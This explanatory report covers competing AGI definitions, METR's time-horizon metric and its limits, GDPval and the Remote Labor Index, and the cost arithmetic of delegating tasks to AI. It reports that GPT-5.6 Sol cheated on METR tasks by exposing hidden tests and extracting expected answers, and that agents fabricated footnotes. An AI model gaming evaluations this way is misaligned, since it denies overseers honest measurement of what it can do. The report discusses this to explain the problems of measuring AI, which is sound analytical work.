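# AI capability thresholds short of AGI: what they mean for markets, security and forecasting

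## What AGI means and why its definitions have come apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and other researchers popularised the term in the early 2000s, when the AI that worked was narrow. A program that filtered spam, for example, could not read postcodes. Several AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and forecasters predict when it will arrive. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports that 29 companies have used AGI-related language in filings with the US securities regulator since January 2023, and that 21 of them began after June 2025.

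AI systems already do expert-level work in many fields, but people disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. A capability threshold is a narrower idea than AGI. It is a level of performance on particular tasks, under particular conditions, that changes what someone should expect or do once a system crosses it. For example, an AI that finds software flaws as well as a professional does has crossed a threshold, and a bank's security team has reason to care immediately, whatever else the system cannot do. How much such thresholds matter by themselves depends on what AGI would add to them, which depends on how AGI is defined.

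### What the main definitions require

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. According to its disclosure, language models drafted the review and people checked it. At least one entry conflates separate ideas. Six ideas cover most of what companies, forecasters and critics mean by AGI.

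| Idea | What a system must do | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Work that has a market value |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do most human professions as well as a typical human, or, in a stricter version, do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Professions or tasks |
| Efficient learning (François Chollet) | Pick up new skills efficiently, outside its training data | Performance on tasks it has never met |
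| A well-educated adult's cognition | Match that adult's breadth and proficiency | Tests that psychologists use on people |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Reach a given percentile of skilled adults across most tasks | A ladder with five rungs |
| Transformative AI | Bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effects on the economy and society |

The charter's wording is attractive because a labour economist could in principle check whether a system meets it. But Sarma and colleagues note that it leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most". OpenAI has also used a different definition elsewhere, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

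Surveys of AI researchers use the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for two different standards. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The more recent survey by Katja Grace and colleagues uses it for unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as Aguilera Briones reports in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Sarma and colleagues use the phrase with both definitions. A forecast of when machines will meet the first standard does not predict when they will meet the second.

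Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skill at a task that is new to it. He leaves out performance because a developer with enough practice data can train a system to do almost any fixed task well. His benchmarks consist of unfamiliar problems that people solve easily. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24 per cent of the private set, according to Aguilera Briones.

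*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the AI debate has largely ignored psychologists' long literature on general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on more than a century of test results, to specify what that standard covers. Ten domains, from general knowledge to reaction speed, are worth ten points each, and 100 points means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Much of the gain came from mathematics (4 to 10), on-the-spot reasoning (0 to 7) and auditory processing (0 to 6). Both models scored 0 on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Both are now old, but the method still applies to their successors. The paper warns that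 the score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. One reason is that a model's failure to retain new information may matter little to an employer with a good database.

DeepMind's researchers replaced the single AGI threshold with a series of levels and rated breadth separately from depth. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. By this account, the general systems of about 2024 were at the lowest level, "Emerging", and AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, was a Virtuoso at one narrow task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the scheme differently, saying that the DeepMind researchers class current systems as "Competent" narrow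 AI and not as AGI at any level.

Transformative AI differs from the other terms because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy proposed it in 2016, and forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. No laboratory test can show that a system is transformative in this sense. The definition also doesn't require generality, so a few narrow systems could in principle meet it. A fully general system would not meet it if its owner never deployed it.

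Aguilera Briones concludes that such definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. Aguilera Briones borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's notion of an essentially contested concept, a word that praises as well as describes, so that competent users keep disagreeing about it even when they share all the facts. The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence fits this pattern, because people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence.

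### Jaggedness, and Toner's case against the word

AI systems are jagged, meaning they are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. If AI had instead improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, one system would have met most of the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them might have had little practical importance.

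The weaknesses that make AI ability jagged keep changing. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, gives a recent example in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026). From a single prompt, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small USB keyboard for which he knew of no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. He also told it to produce original research. It chose the question, found a natural experiment in company registration fees and wrote the analysis. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything, and it did not preregister the study as he had told it to. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with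 a computer, and his verdict is "almost". These are one user's trials, not a controlled test, but they show that the gaps have moved from simple errors towards judgement and taste.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases her case against the term "AGI" on this unevenness. Her 2026 newsletter essay describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the term was useful for years, while AI was still far from all of them, because it indicated something much more capable than a spam filter. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so listeners now take the word to mean different things, such as OpenAI's o3 model with a set of tools, an AI that could run civilisation without humans, or a conscious machine. She would retire the term, and she asks people who expect some great change to name the milestone that will trigger it and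 explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

Toner's argument holds even if some definitions are precise, as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues is. It requires only that precise definitions be met at different times, which is very likely given a model with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

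Her proposed alternative is less convincing. She suggests "superintelligence" for people who mean "far more capable than today", because it is still far enough away to be a clear future goal. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of language models, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. Musk named neither a model nor a standard, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The new term seems to be losing its usefulness in the same way, which supports her diagnosis but weakens her suggestion.

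### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI itself made no formal declaration. Before the launch, Brockman had told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He also conceded that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, and that this had not happened. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived".

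Neither man gave a definition. The omission is awkward for Huang because he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in the spring that AGI already existed. R&D World reported that his standard then was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Saying that AGI arrived in September implies a different standard, and he did not explain what had changed.

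A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's research conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It finds that none of them is a generally accepted empirical test of AGI, and that nobody has run several of them on Astra directly. The strongest evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, on which Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the software around it. ARC Prize, which ran the test, cautions that even saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The society also notes that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, came within days of the AGI claims but was produced by a different, unreleased model, so it is not evidence of what Astra can do.

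People who have worked on general intelligence for decades also disagree about AGI. Musser spoke to three of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and their positions are all compatible with the published benchmark scores. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general although barely articulate. The current use of "AGI" tends to merge generality with level of ability, but they are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman and still narrow. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less than they have. Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

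Before Astra existed, Aguilera Briones examined a similar claim, that the systems of the time were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines had replaced labour. One person selected and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more a demonstration than a finding. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is reason enough to score the claim again under the skill-learning definition, but no benchmark result could settle it under the economic one.

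### The case for keeping the word

Researchers who keep the term mostly accept that it is loose and want to measure it better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats AGI as a milestone important enough to need a robust measure, and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that without this grounding, researchers find it hard to communicate progress and policymakers find it hard to govern. The argument has some merit, because a broad target shows which abilities a string of impressive results leaves out. A mathematics leaderboard, for example, would not have revealed that GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

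A common target also lets forecasters update their estimates. In late November 2026 Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to Inc. Russia. Readers who define AGI differently can still learn something from that 15-point rise, provided that Legg's own definition did not change.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against making AGI the field's main goal. Its table of sample definitions ranges from flexible intelligence with roughly human reliability to an AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AGI is the right goal for now and points to AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that biologists use every day even though it only predicts the structures of biological molecules. Aguilera Briones argues that if a company profits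 from the decision about what counts as AGI, its definition may be sound but someone independent should check it, as with a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

The term "AGI" seems well worth keeping as a name for a distant goal, if the speaker says which definition applies. The case for it is much weaker when AGI is treated as an event that someone announces on a given day and that a contract or law might then depend on.

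### Three stages, and two dates that can both be right

Even people who share a definition of AGI may be forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows, when people use it in ordinary products and workflows. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

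AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when society will change. So one person may predict "AGI by 2030" and another "no major effect on jobs until 2045", and both may be right. The gap between a technology's arrival and its economic effects can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but quick adoption does not establish how long the economy will take to reorganise around a new tool. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment, which would make past lags a poor guide.

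Forecast dates can also differ widely between similar-sounding definitions of the same stage. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Sorting forecasts by stage doesn't resolve every dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. But sorting does help identify which forecast is relevant to a given decision. A ministry planning for unemployment can watch the labour market and adjust as effects appear, but a government worried about cyberattacks has to act on whether a capability exists, because a single capable attacker can do harm long before most firms have deployed anything. The attacker's system need not be an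 AGI under any of the definitions.

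## How a capability threshold is defined and measured

The claim "This AI can do a day of a software engineer's work" is too vague to test as a capability threshold. A testable threshold specifies which tasks the system must do, whose performance it must match, how often it must succeed, how much help it gets, how much it may spend and the test conditions. Changing any one of these can change whether the same system passes.

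### The parts of a threshold

The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that the tasks AI systems can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter when they operate a computer by looking at the screen than when they do software work. If the difference is 100 times, a system that can handle a five-hour programming task can handle only a three-minute task that involves clicking through menus.

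Test designers tend to replace the task they care about with one that is easier to mark. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* cites GPT-4, which passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that practising law requires. Testing AI on real work avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the measure is the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve. AI tools will clear the easy requests first, leaving open the ones AI can't handle, so the score stays near zero however good the systems become. A fixed set of past tasks avoids this until the solutions leak into the training data of later models.

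A capability threshold also depends on which people the AI is compared with. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, timed two groups of people on a small set of its own software fixes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So a company needs a different threshold for replacing a freelancer than for replacing its longest-serving engineer, even if the work is identical.

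A capability threshold also depends on the success rate it requires. On METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the task length drops to about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. The appropriate rate depends on how much harm a failure does and on the cost of checking the work.

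Autonomy is easy to leave out of a threshold's definition because people routinely help AI systems without counting that help. Epoch AI's writer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write one of his newsletter articles and gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, but he still preferred to start again from scratch. If the second revision had been good enough to publish, the model would have passed only a test that allowed help from an editor.

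A cost limit works in a similar way. METR caps the time and amount of text a model may use on each task, then checks whether the cap was too tight, since a model that ran out of budget might succeed with a larger one. A firm has little use for a system that costs more than the engineer it replaces, but an intelligence service looking for a flaw in a rival's network might pay fifty times the engineer's wage. A cost limit that is sensible for the firm would therefore be misleading for the people defending that network.

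Finally, the test conditions include the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. Only the second score would cross a threshold of 90 per cent, so a score is incomplete unless the harness is reported with it. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, while OpenAI's features are more relevant for finding out what the model can do with the best available support.

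### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited attempt to put many different tasks on one scale. The idea of using human time for this goes back at least to Richard Ngo's 2023 proposal, which Kwa and colleagues cite. Ngo suggested comparing AI systems with experts who have a limited amount of time, instead of treating AGI as a single threshold. In his scheme, a "one-hour AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get an hour for each. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and handle most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI would write large applications or found a company.

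METR's measure is much narrower than Ngo's. It covers software tasks and some machine-learning research and cybersecurity, and it gives the task length at which a model fails half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore not a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

The original study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a programmer a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task involved fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task involved making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. METR hired skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead.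 Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each result as a success or a failure.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the probability of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half. β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8 on the same curve.

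In late 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 289 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent on the task suite METR used then. Its odds of success fell from four to one on 27-minute tasks to even on 289-minute tasks. That is a fourfold drop over a 10.7-fold increase in task length, which gives a β of about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the odds by about a third. The formula gives a success rate of about 43 per cent for an eight-hour task, not much worse than the 50 per cent for a task of just under five hours. The curve is equally shallow for shorter tasks, so the predicted success rate reaches 99 per cent only for tasks that a person finishes in about seven seconds.

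That last figure is only illustrative. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. On its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a reliable estimate would need many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

The estimated 99 per cent horizon also depends on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If Opus 4.5 had followed it, a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would have implied a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes rather than seven seconds. But it would also have implied an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, and the measured value was 27, so the pattern fits this model badly. Extending a curve from 80 per cent to 99 is not a sound basis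 for deciding whether to trust an AI system with a task that must not fail.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a recurring task may therefore see far better or worse results than the horizon suggests, and would learn more by trying that task a few times.

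### The latest values and the rate of growth

METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026 and corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March. Metavert gives these values from METR's data file as of early October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
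| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

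Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon had barely changed, but its 80 per cent horizon had nearly doubled, from 27 to 49 minutes. Only the tasks and the fit had changed, not the model. Repeating the calculation above with the new values gives a success rate of about 41 per cent on an eight-hour task, close to the old figure, but the 99 per cent horizon rises from seven seconds to about 45 seconds.

The ranking also depends on the success rate used. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 per cent success but a shorter one at 80 per cent, although the intervals are too wide to be sure of either ordering. A buyer who needs reliable work on short tasks and a security analyst who worries about an occasional success on a long one could reasonably disagree about which model is more capable.

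METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This account is secondhand and gives no interval, so it is safer to treat the figure as a rough magnitude than to add it to the table.

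The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate because all models attempt the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too high, but the ratio between an old model and a new one changes much less. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's later fit for models released since 2023 gives 129 days (104 to 158), and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update. Researchers apply the same method to cyberattacks, and forecasters extend the trend line to predict when AI will manage month-long projects.

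The date a threshold is reached also depends on which humans are used for comparison. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a gap of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that is roughly 10 to 18 months of progress. Two people who agree on every test result could therefore put the date of "a day's work" more than a year apart if one is thinking of a new hire and the other of an experienced colleague.

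### Why the strongest models are the hardest to measure

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to constrain the upper end of the estimate. He gives METR's interval at the time as 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 seemed to be twice as good as the previous leader, but with so few hard tasks left, Lee couldn't tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was noisy. The problem got worse with Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

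Adding longer tasks helps, but someone has to establish how long they take human experts. Paying several experts to spend a month each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that even in the existing suite, METR lacks valid measured times for 29 per cent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the lengths of the tasks added in November as estimates too.

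Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether human time is a good guide to difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI models, and got better predictions on tasks they had held back. METR's assumption was roughly right over most of the range, but tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model that went from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

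Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability directly and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But the flat stretch matters for extrapolation, because nobody knows whether there is another one, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks. A threshold such as "a one-month horizon" is only about two doublings from a working week, but it may be much easier or harder to reach than that suggests.

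Cheating is a separate difficulty, and more tasks won't fix it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

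| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. That makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the assigned work, though it may understate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success makes the figure meaningless as a measure of software engineering, but cheating is evidence of skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which would count towards a different threshold. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its safety judgement on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, from which it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

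Scoring can be too generous or too harsh. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Metavert also describes cases from January in which agents lost marks for aiming for the score that the instructions specified. Faults like these matter more as models improve, because once a model passes nearly every task, a handful of broken ones can decide its score.

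### Tests of wider professional work

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check, which is true of hardly any professional work outside software. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers much more of the economy, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experts reported how long the tasks took and reviewers validated the times. A typical task asks for a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and supplies the files needed to make it. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. At launch, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably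 passed them.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, produced much lower scores than GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The average project had taken about 29 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent at launch met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. That score is too old to describe the systems of late 2026, but it came within weeks of the first GDPval results, so progress in the models can't explain the gap between 2.5 per cent and GDPval's figure of nearly half.

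The two tests set different thresholds. GDPval tests AI on well-specified pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index tests it on whole freelance projects, often with several kinds of file that have to fit together. One bad part can make a whole project unacceptable. If a project had ten independent parts and the AI did each of them acceptably 69 per cent of the time, the whole project would be acceptable only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Real projects aren't so neat, but the example shows how a system could be quite good at the pieces and nearly useless for the whole. The mix of work also differs, since the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio production, where AI agents were weak in 2025. Neither result is a better estimate of "how much professional work AI can do", because the answer depends on how large a unit of work the AI must finish alone.

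Epoch AI argues that GDPval failed as a leading indicator of AI's economic effects, which remained muted even though models matched the experts within months of its release. It attributes this to the need for benchmarks to be cheap to run repeatedly, which favours clean, closed tasks over the messy ones that make up most jobs.

The muted effects alone are weak evidence, because firms take time to adopt a new tool and we'd expect a delay even if GDPval measured job performance perfectly. Epoch AI's own trials are stronger evidence, since the writer was trying to hand over his work and slow adoption wasn't an issue. Besides the newsletter article, he asked for a working copy of an interactive economic model and got a website whose predictions were wrong. He also asked an agent to move a finished article into his publishing software, and it did so but invented footnotes. Only one person ran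 these three trials, using models from early 2026, and he admits that he could have done more to get good results. But each trial included parts of the job that benchmarks usually leave out, and each failed on details that made the output unusable.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's benchmark tasks rarely punish mistakes and never involve other agents. He also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the premise, and its own follow-up work found that AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

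Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", for instance whether the environment changed during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate as on the less messy ones. This suggests that the horizon's growth may be a decent guide to real work, even though its level is a poor one. However, even the messiest tasks in the comparison were scored automatically, which weakens this defence.

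Naam also challenges the growth rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). Using figures OpenAI has released about its internal work, he argues that the length of real research tasks the company's systems complete at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The figures cover only five months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Still, this kind of evidence could settle the question, and it suggests slower growth than the benchmarks do.

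In its November update, METR tried to close part of the gap by including tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also found that the length of checkable tasks models could complete was still growing exponentially. Employers therefore have good reason to try handing over a week of programming if they can specify the work and test the result automatically, but much less reason to hand over decisions about what is worth building.

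## When it pays to hand an expert's task to an AI system

A firm should gain from delegating a task to an AI system if trying the AI first lowers the average cost of the task, including the cost of paying someone to check the work and sometimes redo it. The system doesn't have to be an AGI, or even as good as the person who does the task now.

Suppose a person charges *H* for the task, an AI attempt costs *A* and checking the result costs *V*. The attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If it isn't, the firm discards it and pays the person to do the task from scratch. Delegation then pays when

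$$A + V + (1-p)H < H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{A+V}{H}$$

An expert might charge $400 for a task that an AI system can attempt for $10. If checking the result costs $75, delegation breaks even at a success rate of 85/400, or about 21%, so trying a system that fails three times out of four can save money. If checking costs $300, because the checker has to reconstruct most of the work, the break-even rate is 310/400, or about 78%. The system may be equally skilled in both cases. Making it free would lower either threshold by only 2.5 percentage points.

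*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. On average, an expert cost $361 per task and a review cost $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per attempt, 474 times less than an expert. But experts preferred its work only 39% of the time, so after including the cost of reviewing every attempt and redoing the rejected ones, the total cost fell by a factor of only 1.18. At these average costs, a model has to succeed about 24% of the time to break even. The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, would have raised the total cost by about a tenth.

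The calculation is strict in one respect, because it counts any deliverable that didn't beat the expert's as a failure. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only that 29%, its bill would fall by a factor of about 2.4.

Review time limits how much a better model can save. Reviews took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for doing the task by hand. Lijo, an independent researcher, points out in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) that even a perfect model with GPT-5's speed would make this workflow at most 3.6 times faster, unless reviews also got quicker.

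### Errors that checking misses

The rule so far assumes that the checker catches every failure. Let *s* be the share of bad attempts that the check catches, and *L* the loss from one that gets through. The expected cost of delegating becomes

$$A + V + (1-p)\left[sH + (1-s)L\right]$$

If the task costs $400, the attempt $10 and the check $75, and the check catches nine bad attempts in ten, the break-even success rate depends heavily on *L*:

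| Loss from a missed error | Success rate at which delegation breaks even |
|---|---|
| $400 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 32% |
| $10,000 | 77% |
| $100,000 | 97% |

A $10,000 liability therefore raises the threshold about as much as quadrupling the price of the check did. A fair comparison also has to include the expert's mistakes. If the expert's work contained a $10,000 error 2% of the time, doing the task by hand would cost $600 on average, and the 77% in the table would fall to about 67%.

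Patwardhan and colleagues left such losses out of their calculation, but experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. Even if reviewers caught nine in ten of these failures, a loss of about $30,000 from each one they missed would wipe out the average saving of $54 per task.

A firm that doesn't know its error rates in advance can measure them in a trial. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the increase in the error rate to find the longest a correction can take before the tool stops saving time. One of his examples is an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants an ordinary-looking task that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and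 some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

The person who decides to delegate a task may also not be the one who bears the loss if it goes wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output. In its illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Using the AI saves the worker effort, but the employer has more at stake, so the worker can benefit from delegating even when it harms the employer. Staff enthusiasm for AI is therefore weak evidence that the firm is saving money.

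### How much checking to buy

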